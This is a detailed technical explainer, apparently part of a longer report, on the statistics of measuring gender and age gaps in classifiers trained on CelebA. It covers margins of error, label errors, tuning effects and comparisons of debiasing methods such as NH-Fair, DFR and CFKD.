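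The standard error can also take the grouping into account directly. The clustered version given by Bowyer and colleagues is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{people}}\;\sum_{i \ne j}(y_i - a)(y_j - a)}$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *i* and *j* are different photographs of the same person. With an accuracy of 85%, two wrong answers for the same person add 0.72 to the sum each time the pair is counted, while one right and one wrong answer subtract 0.13. Errors concentrated on a few people therefore widen the margin. In simulations with few questions, however, this interval was still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

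Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied the problem in face verification, where a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. In one example, they simulated two programs with the same 10% error rate, tested on 50 people with five images each. Wilson intervals that ignored the repeated people, and two kinds of bootstrap, would have led a researcher to conclude that one program was worse. Wilson intervals that accounted for the repeated people would not have. They were also the only intervals that stayed accurate both with repeated people and with very low error rates.

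Verification compares pairs of images, so its results depend on one another in a more complicated way than a hair classifier's, but a similar adjustment is possible for the classifier. A simple version uses the effective sample size in the Wilson formula. For 153 right answers on 180 images of blond men, the interval is 79.1% to 89.5% if the images are independent and 76.2% to 90.9% if the effective sample size is only 90. The bootstrap can also resample people instead of images, keeping all photographs of a person together, but Fogliato and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow when errors are rare.

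The retinal test may have the same weakness, because its dataset contains two photographs from each patient, one per eye. If the test set included both eyes of every patient, and results for the two eyes had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the original 10.5-point gap would rise from 8.8 to 10.7 points, and the gap would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

### Reweighting instead of discarding images

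A researcher who already has the full test set does not need to throw images away to count every subgroup equally. The unweighted group mean does this with all the images. If $w_g$ is the weight on each subgroup's accuracy, here 0.25, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}}$$

For measures such as AUC, which use individual scores, each image in subgroup *g* gets the weight $1/(4n_g)$.

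The table compares the two approaches' 95% margins of error, in percentage points, on CelebA's official test set, assuming 85% accuracy on every subgroup and independent images.

| Measure | Balanced subsample, 720 images | All 19,962 images, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted group mean | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy gap, with both hair classes counted equally | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| True-positive-rate gap | 7.4 | 5.4 |
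| Accuracy on blond men | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Reweighting roughly halves the first two margins and only requires running the classifier on more images. It also removes the arbitrary choice of which images to include, since two researchers who each draw 180 non-blond women at random will get slightly different results from the same classifier.

The margin for blond men does not change, because both approaches use the same 180 photographs. Adding the 182 blond men from the validation set would reduce it to 3.7 points, but the developer would need other images to choose the model.

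## What CelebA's label errors do to group results

Testing on more photographs reduces sampling error but does not correct wrong labels. If an annotator marked a brown-haired man as blond, his photograph counts towards the wrong subgroup, and a classifier that recognises his brown hair is scored as wrong. CelebA contains many such errors, and they can distort measured accuracy most in the smallest subgroups.

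### How a few wrong labels can fill a small subgroup

Suppose, for illustration, that annotators wrongly labelled 1% of the roughly 7,535 non-blond men in the official test set as blond. About 75 of the 180 men labelled blond (42%) would then not be blond. A perfect classifier would score only about 58% on that subgroup, although its average accuracy would fall by just 0.4 points.

| Non-blond men wrongly labelled blond | Images | Share of the 180 "blond men" | Perfect classifier's score on the subgroup |
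|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 19 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 38 | 21% | 79% |
| 1% | 75 | 42% | 58% |
| 2% | 151 | 84% | 16% |

The effect is this large because non-blond men outnumber blond men by 42 to 1. Among women the ratio is only 4 to 1, so with the same 1% error rate, mislabeled images would make up just 4% of the "blond women".

For a classifier that also makes mistakes of its own, the measured accuracy on blond men is

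$$a_{\text{measured}} = (1-r)\,a + r f$$

Here *r* is the share of the subgroup whose hair is not blond, *a* is the share of the real blond men that the classifier labels blond, and *f* is the share of the mislabelled men that it labels blond. If *r* is 42%, *a* is 90% and *f* is 2%, the classifier would score 53%, which could be mistaken for a result of standard training.

Labelling blond men as non-blond has a different effect. If annotators had made this mistake with 75 men, a perfect classifier would still score 100% on the 180 men labelled blond and 99% on the men labelled non-blond. But the 180 would probably be the men with the most obviously blond hair, so an imperfect classifier's accuracy on them would overstate its accuracy on blond men in general.

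### How often the labels are wrong

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) report the most detailed check of CelebA's labels in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random images. The researchers also used face-recognition software and manual inspection to find 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and counted how often the original labels differed within a pair.

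In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) had the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT label another 1,000 random images. Two reviewers then re-annotated every label where the model's answer differed from CelebA's. The blond hair labels differed for 130 images, and the reviewers agreed with the model on 116 of them.

| Attribute | Two annotators disagreed | Duplicates had conflicting labels | Reviewers sided with the model against CelebA |
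|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Blond_Hair | 10.1% | 2.2% | 11.6% |
| Smiling | 14.1% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| Young | 16.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Wavy_Hair | 29.9% | 8.7% | 19.0% |
| Attractive | 37.7% | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| High_Cheekbones | 51.2% | 6.8% | 22.4% |

The duplicates give much lower figures because they measure only consistency. If each blond label had an independent chance of being wrong, conflicts in 2.2% of pairs would imply an error rate of about 1.1%. But an annotator who always labels dark blond hair as non-blond creates no conflicts, even if reviewers would call it blond. Much of the disagreement about blond hair is therefore probably about which shades count as blond. For high cheekbones, the target label in MultiCelebA, two people agreed no more often than they would by chance, so it is hard to say what a correct label would be.

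Other estimates cover many attributes at once. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of images have one or more wrong labels, and suggests that CelebA may be unsuitable as a general benchmark for tasks with a rare class. Each image has 40 labels, so a 1% label error rate would be enough to affect a third of images if errors were independent and equally common across attributes. *MAAD-Face* (2020) compared CelebA's labels with human judgements and found that 85% of the labels were correct. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), a careful review of 100 random images found errors in 15.

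Wu and colleagues also audited the 12 attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. For one of these, Bald, mislabelled images from a large group made up much of a small one. Of the images labelled bald, 43.4% showed people who were not bald, while only 0.4% of the images labelled not bald were wrong. About 3% of the images in the duplicate pairs are labelled bald. At that rate, wrongly labelling about 1.3% of all images as bald would be enough to make 43% of the "bald" images wrong.

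The audit left out blond hair because the annotators disagreed about it too often. None of these studies relabelled the blond men as a group, so nobody has measured *r* for the subgroup that matters most on the hair task. Lu and Zhong's 11.6% covers women and men together, does not separate the two directions of error, and misses any error that the model shared with CelebA.

*Bias Mimicking* (2022) asked three annotators to compare pairs of images, then excluded the Heavy_Makeup task because its labels were noisy and its rarest test group was very small.

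### Whether label errors explain low scores on blond men

Standard training scored 47.7% on its worst group in the comparison by Jo and colleagues. Could much of that shortfall come from wrong test labels? The results of other methods limit how much it could be. PDE scored at least 91.0% on every subgroup, so it labelled at most 9% of non-blond men blond. If the mislabelled men look like other non-blond men, the formula above gives

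$$0.91 \le (1-r) + 0.09\,r, \qquad \text{so } r \le 0.099$$

Apart from sampling error, at most about 18 of the 180 labels could then be wrong, far fewer than the 75 in the illustration.

However, the argument does not rule out consistent labelling errors. Annotators may have tended to label men with light brown hair blond, for example, and PDE could have learned to do the same from the training labels. A standard classifier that correctly labelled these men non-blond would then have lower measured accuracy.

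Models that never trained on CelebA's labels are a better test, because they cannot have learned the annotators' habits from them. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 such models, all similar to CLIP, on the hair task. Blond men were typically the worst group. Models trained on DFN-5B, a large filtered collection of captioned images, averaged 86.2% worst-group accuracy. On average, they classified as blond at least 86% of the men with CelebA's blond label and at most 14% of the men without it, so most men with the label must look blonder than most men without it.

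Model size mattered less than the training data. In 16 of 26 comparisons that changed only model size, the larger model had lower worst-group accuracy.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, report an even higher score on blond men. They asked Qwen2-VL, a multimodal language model with no training on the task, whether the person in each image had blond hair:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
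| Blond | 96.63% | 98.28% |
| Non-blond | 81.70% | 74.84% |

They argue that the remaining gender gap means little, because the labels are noisy and, in many images where the model's answer differs from CelebA's label, the hair colour is ambiguous even to humans. The accuracy they report on men labelled blond is strong evidence that most of these men have recognisably blond hair. But Qwen2-VL also answered "blond" for 18% of the men and 25% of the women labelled non-blond. In CelebA's proportions, about nine in ten of the men it called blond are labelled non-blond. Its worst group is non-blond women, at 74.84%, well below Group DRO's worst-group accuracy.

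The ambiguous examples that Hosseini and colleagues print are all images that CelebA labels blond and the model called non-blond. Disagreements of this type make up less than 2% of the model's disagreements with CelebA. In the rest, the model called people blond whom CelebA labels non-blond, and the printed examples don't show how many of those were ambiguous. If LLaVA-NeXT also tends to call more people blond than CelebA does, most of the 116 labels that Lu and Zhong's reviewers rejected may be non-blond labels on people with blond hair. Such errors would not lower the measured accuracy on blond men.

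Another experiment, described in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), removed the link between hair and gender from the training data by using equal numbers of images from all four subgroups. It also used a loss function designed to discourage shortcuts. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 89%. The images it got wrong included a blond man mislabelled as non-blond and a non-blond woman mislabelled as blond. Label errors therefore account for some of the 11 points between 89% and 100%, but they are a poor explanation for a drop from 89% to below 50%.

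*Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that classifiers use gender. It compares heatmaps of the image regions that influence a classifier's answers. The labels for blond and wavy hair have similar correlations with "Male", but the heatmap for blond hair overlapped more with the heatmap for "Male". Wrong labels alone would not obviously produce that pattern. The evidence is limited because a heatmap shows which regions influence a classifier, but not which features it uses there.

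A model's stated reasons don't settle the question. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) examined the written reasoning of vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the hair task. Many mentioned the person's gender, but none gave it as a reason for the choice of hair colour.

Label errors are therefore a weak explanation for scores near 40% or 50%, but a serious problem for comparisons near 90%. Each image in this subgroup counts for 0.56 points, so PDE's 0.6-point lead over POTER could come from a single wrong label. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a method could score above 90% only by reproducing some of the errors.

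Label errors also affect training. At the illustrative 1% rate, 669 of the 1,387 "blond men" in the training set would not be blond, and reweighting would repeat those images as often as the correct ones. JTT would also repeat many of them, because its first model would probably misclassify them. Jo and colleagues deliberately corrupted training labels in small subgroups and found that this seriously harmed even a method designed for noisy labels. They assumed clean validation labels, but CelebA's validation labels come from the same source as its training labels.

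### Errors in the gender and age labels

A wrong gender label moves an image into another group without changing the right answer for hair. If these errors are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, they shrink the gap:

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - s_w - s_m) \times \text{true gap}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of people labelled women whom careful viewers of the photograph would classify as men, and $s_m$ is the share of people labelled men whom they would classify as women. Such viewers' judgement is the only standard available for calling a label wrong. Wu and colleagues found that 4.2% of the "Male" labels they audited were wrong, compared with 0.18% of the labels for women. At those rates, a true ten-point gap between all women and all men would appear as 9.6 points.

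The effect on blond men could be much larger. If 4.2% of the 7,715 men in the test set were really women, and 20% of those women were blond, about 65 of the 180 "blond men" would be women. A classifier that recognises 85% of blond women and 40% of blond men would then have a measured accuracy of 56% on "blond men", and the true-positive-rate gap would shrink from 45 points to 29. This probably overstates the effect. The 4.2% comes from 21 errors in 500 images, and the duplicates and Lu and Zhong's re-annotation both suggest that gender labels are more reliable than that.

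Errors in group labels can also create a gap where none exists. For example, a classifier might be right 90% of the time on both 1,000 young people and 1,000 old people. If annotators label 100 of the young people old because their photographs are poor, and the classifier is right on only half of those photographs, measured accuracy becomes 94.4% for people labeled young and 86.4% for people labeled old, an eight-point age gap caused entirely by the label errors.

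CelebA also gives no age at which a person stops being "Young". Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of people under 30, 90% of those between 30 and 50, and 80% of those over 50, and the three groups are equally large. The age gap is 10 points if "young" means under 30 and 12.5 points if it means under 50. If annotators each used their own cut-off, the result would be a mixture of the two.

Wrong group labels in training can widen the gap between groups in the finished model. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) presents a method that compresses a training set while trying to keep it fair to each group. On a set of coloured digits, the method's equalized odds gap rose from 13.0 points with correct group labels to 17.9 points with half the group labels replaced by wrong ones, while accuracy stayed close to 94%.

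### What a gap on these labels can show about people

A gender gap on the hair task is the difference in how often a classifier's predictions match CelebA's labels for people the annotators perceived as women and people they perceived as men. It is useful evidence of how the classifier would perform on similar photographs, since the classifier can only use people's appearance. It doesn't measure the gap between groups defined by gender identity, and Park and He limit their findings in the same way. CelebA also has no category for non-binary people, and celebrities' hair, makeup and lighting differ from those in most people's photographs.

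An age gap is harder to interpret. Park and He found that the "Young" label correlates at about 0.25 with both heavy makeup and lipstick, which annotators recorded mostly on women. The women in CelebA may be younger than the men, makeup may make people look younger, or annotators may have applied a different standard to each gender. CelebA doesn't record ages, so it can't be used to tell these explanations apart. Even a classifier that is equally accurate for people labeled "young" and "old" could be much less accurate for people over 70.

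To measure the double standard in the "Attractive" labels, Park and He assigned each image to the group of traits that best described it and estimated how often annotators had called the person attractive. In the group marked by youth, makeup and smiling, annotators called an estimated 75% of women and 28% of men attractive. In the group marked by ageing, facial hair and heavier build, the estimates were 6% for women and 10% for men. The second group contains few women, so the size of that contrast is uncertain. The estimates describe how annotators judged these photographs and do not show that they would have labelled the same person differently if they had seen that person as the other gender.

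Park and He also trained a ResNet-18 to predict the "attractive" label. Its accuracy was 11.7 points higher for older men (92.0%) than for older women (80.3%). But its average precision, which measures how well its scores pick out the people labelled attractive, was 0.40 for older men and 0.80 for older women. Annotators probably labelled so few older men attractive that answering "no" was nearly always right, so the higher accuracy for older men is not evidence that the model judges them better.

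## Comparing debiasing methods fairly

On the hair task, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% in the comparison by Jo and colleagues and 79.7% in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. PDE's 91.0% is 43 points above the first figure but only 11 above the second. The 32-point difference between the baselines probably comes mostly from how each team tuned its models and chose the final one, and better tuning can help any method. A comparison of debiasing methods has to hold these choices constant, or improvements that came from them may be attributed to the method.

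### Networks, optimisers and tuning budgets

Two debiasing methods should be compared using the same network and pretraining. Tan and colleagues tested the effects of these choices while building NH-Fair, their benchmark for fairness without harm. Pretraining on ImageNet generally raised accuracy, most clearly on small datasets, but did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. Network depth had little effect on CelebA's wavy-hair task. With standard training, the gender gap was 6.76 points for a ResNet-18 and 7.16 for a ResNet-50, and their accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other.

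The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the network's weights, made a larger difference. The table gives means and standard deviations over repeated runs of standard training on the same task.

| Optimiser | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.57% ± 0.18 | 6.76 ± 0.34 |
| Adagrad | 86.65% ± 0.14 | 7.33 ± 0.27 |
| AdamW | 86.48% ± 0.14 | 7.67 ± 0.12 |
| Adam | 86.11% ± 0.43 | 7.89 ± 0.29 |

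Switching from Adam to SGD narrows the gap by 1.13 points, more than any of the 13 debiasing methods in the benchmark did on this task. A team that trained its baseline with Adam and its new method with SGD could therefore report a fairness gain even if the method had no effect. SGD did better on CelebA but Adam did better on a set of skin photographs, so using one optimiser for everything doesn't solve the problem. Tan and colleagues recommend tuning the optimiser and its learning rate separately for each method and dataset.

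A fair comparison requires a tuning budget, because researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more than its rivals. Giving every method the same number of trials is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't equalise the effort. LAFTR, an adversarial method, took 176 seconds per round on CelebA, compared with 113 for standard training. The same number of trials also covers a smaller share of the possible combinations when a method has more settings.

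### How group labels enter through the validation set

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling and reweighting with the leading methods. These two simple methods matched the elaborate ones, trained faster and added no settings to tune. The researchers also concluded that group labels matter most for choosing the final model and much less for training it.

JTT, for example, uses no gender labels in training, but a developer still has to decide how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the images it gets wrong. Each combination of settings produces a different model, and choosing the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set requires a gender label for every validation image. In that case, the labels help determine which model the paper reports, so describing the method as using "no group labels" is accurate only for training.

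The validation labels could also be used to train a model. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, enough to refit a final layer on a balanced set of 728 images, as DFR does. It would therefore be unfair to compare JTT, selected using these labels, only with standard training selected without them. The comparison should include standard training selected by the same rule and DFR given the same labels.

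A developer without gender labels could choose a model by its accuracy on all blond people. Men make up 6% of the blond validation images, so raising accuracy on blond men from 40% to 90% would add three points to this measure, compared with less than half a point to average accuracy. This makes it a much weaker signal than worst-group accuracy, but a better one than average accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy is the most direct criterion for choosing a model, but it is noisy. At a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error on 182 blond men is 2.6 points. If two models have true accuracies of 88% and 85% on blond men and their errors are independent, the worse model will score higher about one time in five.

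Trying more settings inflates the best validation score. If 50 models all had a true accuracy of 85% on blond men, the highest validation score among them would average about 91% if their errors were independent, or about 89% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Choosing among equally good models does no harm, but the winning validation score is four to six points too high, and this overestimate grows with the number of settings a method tries. The published accuracy must therefore come from the test set.

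### NH-Fair's comparison of tuned methods

Tan and colleagues published the results of NH-Fair in February 2026. They compared standard training with 13 methods on seven datasets:

- CelebA, UTKFace and FairFace, which contain faces
- Facet, where the task is to tell whether a person's face is visible
- HAM10000 and Fitz17k, which contain photographs of skin conditions
- Waterbirds

For each method and dataset, the researchers ran 100 to 200 trials over optimisers, learning rates, weight penalties and the method's own settings, then averaged five runs with the chosen settings. The project took over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

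The standard model was chosen by distance to the optimum and the debiased models by the no-harm zones, both on validation images. Both rules use group labels, so even the methods that train without these labels relied on them for model selection. The CelebA images were divided at random instead of by the official split. The same celebrity can therefore appear in both training and test images, so the accuracies are not comparable with those on the official test set.

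The table gives the wavy-hair results for six of the 13 methods. Random augmentation randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images. FSCL trains the network to give images of the same class similar features regardless of gender. In the last column, a verdict held if the model fell in the same no-harm zone on the test set as on the validation set.

| Method | Accuracy | Gender gap | Equalized odds score | Datasets on which the verdict held |
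|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.57% ± 0.18 | 6.76 ± 0.34 | 81.91 ± 0.58 | – |
| Random augmentation | 86.72% ± 0.19 | 6.80 ± 0.44 | 81.73 ± 1.12 | 7 of 7 |
| DFR | 86.58% ± 0.15 | 6.74 ± 0.41 | 81.83 ± 0.71 | 2 of 7 |
| LAFTR | 86.55% ± 0.19 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 81.15 ± 1.66 | 3 of 7 |
| Group DRO | 86.12% ± 0.17 | 6.31 ± 0.51 | 78.73 ± 1.30 | 4 of 7 |
| Gap penalty | 85.62% ± 0.59 | 5.90 ± 0.89 | 93.94 ± 5.76 | 2 of 7 |
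| FSCL | 85.61% ± 0.14 | 7.35 ± 0.59 | 85.45 ± 1.44 | 5 of 7 |

Only the gap penalty, Group DRO and DFR had a smaller average gap than standard training, by 0.86, 0.45 and 0.02 points respectively. With five runs each, a t-test that allows for unequal variances gives p-values of about 0.10 for the gap penalty's reduction and 0.15 for Group DRO's, so run-to-run variation could explain either one. There is stronger evidence that these two methods lowered accuracy, with p-values of about 0.02 for the gap penalty and 0.004 for Group DRO.

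On equalized odds, by contrast, the gap penalty's 12-point improvement and Group DRO's three-point drop are both large relative to the spread between runs.

Across all methods and datasets, the validation verdict held on the test set in 49 of 90 cases. DFR looked best for every group on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets. This may be because DFR, in its original form, refits its final layer on validation images, which would inflate its validation scores. The zones also have no margin of tolerance, so a change of a tenth of a point can reverse a verdict.

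Random augmentation was in the optimal zone on all seven datasets, in both validation and testing, and Tan and colleagues recommend trying it before more specialised methods. This is sensible, since augmentation takes little compute and raised overall performance on every dataset. But its accuracy or AUC gap was wider than that of standard training on five of the seven. A method can widen the gap and still be in the optimal zone, which requires only that no group does worse than under standard training. On HAM10000, performance for the worse-served age group did not improve, and the gap grew from 4.11 to 4.99 points. Readers who care about the gap itself would judge the method less favourably.

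### What the rank tests could detect

To compare methods across datasets, Tan and colleagues used a Friedman test followed by a Nemenyi test. Both use ranks instead of raw scores, so a large difference on one dataset cannot dominate. The methods get ranks from best to worst on each dataset, and the Friedman test asks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. The Nemenyi test then compares pairs of methods. Two average ranks differ significantly if they are further apart than the critical difference:

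$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here *k* is the number of methods, *N* is the number of datasets, and *q* is a constant that grows with *k*. The ranking covers 13 methods, including standard training, and leaves out one debiasing method that cannot handle FairFace's seven classes. With seven datasets and a 5% significance level, *q* is 3.31 and the critical difference is 6.9 places.

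No two methods differ significantly on the accuracy gap, where average ranks calculated from the published results range from 4.1 for Group DRO to 9.9 for resampling. On overall performance, random augmentation is significantly better than the gap penalty, with an average rank of 3.0 compared with 10.1.

Tan and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods do not significantly outperform well-tuned standard training. The rank test is weak evidence for this. Standard training has an average rank of 6.1 on overall performance, so even a method that came first on all seven datasets would lead it by only 5.1 places, which is too small to be significant under the Nemenyi test. The CelebA results support the conclusion more directly, since the largest improvement in the accuracy gap was smaller than the effect of changing the optimiser.

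### Whether benchmarks agree on the ranking

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can perform poorly on another. They set out three conditions a benchmark should meet to test methods meaningfully, and found that some existing benchmarks don't meet all three. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

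The NH-Fair results contain similar disagreements. The gap penalty had the smallest accuracy gap of the 13 ranked methods on CelebA and UTKFace and the smallest AUC gap on Fitz17k, but the largest gap on Facet. DFR raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 89.8% and the equalized odds score from 66.5 to 97.8, but performed almost the same as standard training on CelebA. Tan and colleagues suspect that a link between birds and backgrounds is easier to remove than differences between groups of people, and advise against relying on Waterbirds to judge fairness.

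Some of this disagreement is probably noise. On Facet, the gap was 6.26 points (standard deviation 1.66) with the gap penalty and 4.31 points (standard deviation 1.13) with standard training, so five more runs could change the order. DFR's improvement on Waterbirds is far too large for noise to explain.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is another independent benchmark that covers changes in the mix of subgroups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list it among several such comparisons and describe the results as often mixed, with standard training sometimes matching or outperforming the leading debiasing methods.

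### A comparison with two blond men for validation

Delzer and Bender published their own comparison in April 2026 to test how correction methods perform when data are scarce, as in medicine. On most datasets, they gave each method only 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one version of the hair task, 1% of these images showed blond men, eight in the training set and two in the validation set. The test set was much larger and included 165 blond men.

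The comparison applied every method to the same biased ResNet-18. Besides DFR and Group DRO, it included three methods that use techniques for explaining a model's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to gender and removes it. RR-ClArC penalises the model for being sensitive to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits photographs until the model's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the hair colour has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited photograph to the training set with the correct label.

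| Method | Accuracy on the worst group | Correct out of 165 | Unweighted group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.6% | 67 | 76.2% |
| DFR | 41.8% | 69 | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 43.0% | 71 | 77.2% |
| P-ClArC | 55.8% | 92 | 77.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 66.1% | 109 | 78.6% |
| CFKD | 67.9% | 112 | 87.2% |

The counts assume that blond men were the worst group each time, which fits all six percentages. CFKD also had the highest unweighted group mean in six of the nine comparisons across all datasets. But on one version of a breast-cancer dataset, it didn't improve the mean, and DFR came first.

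All methods had a common starting point, but it put some at a disadvantage. DFR works best with images that the original model has not seen, but here it had 32 images from the model's own training set. The model already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. Group DRO normally trains a model from the beginning, but here it had to repair a finished one. CFKD needed no gender labels, but its teacher was a second classifier trained on a balanced version of the data, standing in for a human expert. This gave CFKD a source of information the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender acknowledge DFR's handicap and accept it to keep the starting point common. The results are therefore good evidence about repairing an existing model with very little data, but much weaker evidence about which method is best when CelebA's full training set is available.

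Model selection was also difficult because the validation set contained only two blond men, so accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 40% of blond men would classify both photographs correctly 16% of the time, so a search over 50 such models would find about eight with a perfect score on that group. P-ClArC had its highest validation score when the correction was applied after the network's first layer, but its highest test score when it was applied after the sixth. Delzer and Bender conclude that the lack of validation images from small groups makes tuning unreliable, and call it a significant obstacle to using these methods where safety matters.

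### Variation between runs and variation between test sets

Training twice with the same method gives two different models because the random starting weights and image order differ. Papers often report the standard deviation over several runs, as NH-Fair does. If every run uses the same test set, the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the results would change with other test photographs.

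For a mean accuracy over *K* runs on the same *n* images, a rough standard error that includes both sources is

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *p* is the accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 3.7 points for standard training at 79.7%. With five runs, the first term alone would give a standard error of 1.7 points. Adding the second term for 180 blond men doubles it to about 3.4. More runs shrink only the first term, so no number of repetitions can bring the standard error much below three points. The formula slightly overstates the total, because some randomness from training also affects the second term.

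The standard deviations that Tan and colleagues report for CelebA may reflect differences in both training and test images. Their CLIP model was fixed and needed no training, so its accuracy should not vary on the same images. Its standard deviation was zero on FairFace and Waterbirds but 0.41 points on CelebA, probably because each CelebA run drew a new random test set.

### A paired test on 180 blond men

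When two models classify the same photographs, both are right or both are wrong on most of them, and these images can't be used to determine which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the images that exactly one model classifies correctly. If the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the correct one on any of these images.

Suppose 12 of the 180 blond men are right only with method A and five only with method B. Method A is ahead by seven images, or 3.9 points. The p-value is the probability that 17 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5, in either direction:

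$$p = 2\sum_{i=12}^{17}\binom{17}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{17} = 2 \times \frac{9{,}402}{131{,}072} \approx 0.14$$

A difference this large would occur about one time in seven between equally good models, so the test doesn't establish that method A is better. A split of 13 to 4 would just reach the usual 5% threshold, with a p-value of 0.049.

Pairing still helps. If both models are right on 145 other images, their accuracies are 87.2% and 83.3%. Treating these as independent results gives a margin of error of 7.3 points for the difference, compared with 4.5 points for the paired calculation. How much pairing helps depends on how often the models disagree:

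| Right only with A | Right only with B | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3.9 points | 0.016 |
| 12 | 5 | 3.9 points | 0.14 |
| 40 | 33 | 3.9 points | 0.48 |

The two accuracies alone are therefore not always enough to tell whether a difference is significant, and papers rarely publish the model's answer for each image. In the comparison by Delzer and Bender, Group DRO classified four more blond men correctly than the uncorrected model. That difference cannot be significant, because the p-value would be 0.125 even if Group DRO was also right on every image the uncorrected model classified correctly. CFKD's lead of three images over RR-ClArC cannot be significant either, since its lowest possible p-value is 0.25. By contrast, CFKD's gain of 45 images over the uncorrected model has a p-value below 0.001 however the two sets of answers overlap.

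McNemar's test compares two trained models, so a significant result could still reflect a lucky training run. To compare the methods themselves, researchers have to train each one several times and evaluate every model on the same images. McNemar's test also assumes that the images are independent, so its p-value is too small when several photographs show the same person.

### Many methods and one test set

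Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If ten new methods are all exactly as good as the baseline, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly different at the 5% level is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.005 here. If a method and the baseline disagree on 17 of the 180 blond men, the method would then need to be right on 15 of them and the baseline on 2, a lead of 7.2 percentage points.

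The main NH-Fair table compares 13 methods with standard training on five measures and up to seven datasets, which gives about 450 comparisons. If no method had any effect, about 22 of these would still be significant at the 5% level. Tan and colleagues highlight every result that is better than standard training, however small the improvement, so the highlighting alone is not evidence of an effect.

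Researchers have also used the same 180 test images of blond men since 2019. Even if nobody tunes on them directly, teams are more likely to publish methods that score well on them, and later teams build on those methods. If all twelve methods in the table by Jo and colleagues had a true accuracy of 88% on blond men, the best score would average about 92% with independent errors and about 91% with errors correlated at 0.5. PDE may well be better than the other methods, but leading that table with 91.0% is weak evidence of that.

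New photographs would be the best remedy. Without them, a team could divide CelebA's celebrities into five parts and train five times, holding out a different part for testing each time. Each of the 1,749 images of blond men would then be tested once, and the margin of error at 85% accuracy would fall from 5.2 points to about 1.7. This would require five times as much training, and the results would not be comparable with those in earlier papers.

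Copying baseline results from earlier papers saves computation, but those results depend on the earlier team's network, tuning and selection rule. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% from standard training with the usual settings, and 47.8% with the best settings from their search. Jo and colleagues list 47.7% in their table, which is almost the same as the second figure, though this doesn't prove that anyone copied the result. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7%, so a much stronger baseline was possible by 2021. Researchers should compare a new method with at least standard training and simple reweighting, and rerun both with the same network, number of trials and validation labels.
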